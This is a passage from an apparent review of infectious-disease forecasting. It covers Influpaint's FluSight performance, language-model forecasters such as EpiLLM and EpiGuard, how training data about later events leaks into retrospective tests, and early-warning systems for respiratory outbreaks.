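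Influpaint fills in many weeks at once, so it avoids the build-up of errors in recursive forecasts. It also produces many possible seasons, so it can keep the waves that an average would flatten. It took part in FluSight in real time from 2022 to 2025. Its accuracy improved substantially over those three seasons, and by 2024–25 its forecasts were highly accurate but somewhat overconfident.

That record is encouraging for forecasts a few weeks ahead, but it doesn't test forecasts that reach months into the season, where learning the shape of whole seasons should help most. EpiCastBench and IDOBE don't fill this gap, because neither includes models with transmission equations. Panja and colleagues list adding such models as future work.

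### Language models as forecasters

Language models can also make forecasts themselves or choose which forecasting model to use. *EpiLLM* (2025) converts case data from many places into input for a language model, which then predicts the next values in the sequence. The paper reports better results than the methods it compared, and further gains with scale.

*EpiGuard* (2026) uses a language model as an agent that assesses the evidence, picks from a pool of forecasting models and writes a report. It also saves procedures that worked to reuse and refine them. In one case study, it used 12 weeks of counts to forecast the next four weeks of an outbreak of cyclosporiasis, an intestinal illness, and predicted the rise before the official notice. One successful case is not enough to estimate how often the system would miss an outbreak or raise a false alarm.

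Retrospective tests are especially unreliable for language models. Text from 2022 or later covers Omicron, so a model trained on it can't be fairly tested on forecasts from October 2021, even if the prompt contains only earlier case counts. The problem gets worse at longer horizons, because the unexpected events that make long forecasts fail are the ones people write about most. A language model that writes forecasting code could also build this knowledge into its programs. Google's results for 2025–26 avoid the problem because the season had not happened yet.

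Machine learning may also give more warning without predicting counts further ahead. Garrido-Garcia, Clemente and colleagues (2026), in *A real-time early warning system to anticipate respiratory disease outbreaks*, combine Google searches with official data to predict when outbreaks will begin. They note that American surveillance runs one to two weeks behind events, so recognising an outbreak without that delay would gain as much time as forecasting one to two weeks further ahead. WSB-TV's *The CDC says it can now predict flu surges earlier than ever* (October 2026) reported on a new CDC tool that predicts influenza peaks up to three weeks early. Three weeks is the best case, and it is not yet known how well the tool will work this winter.

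CDC has not lengthened its published forecasts of influenza admissions in response to these advances, although it had 53 eligible forecasts from 43 groups to combine on 2 December 2026.
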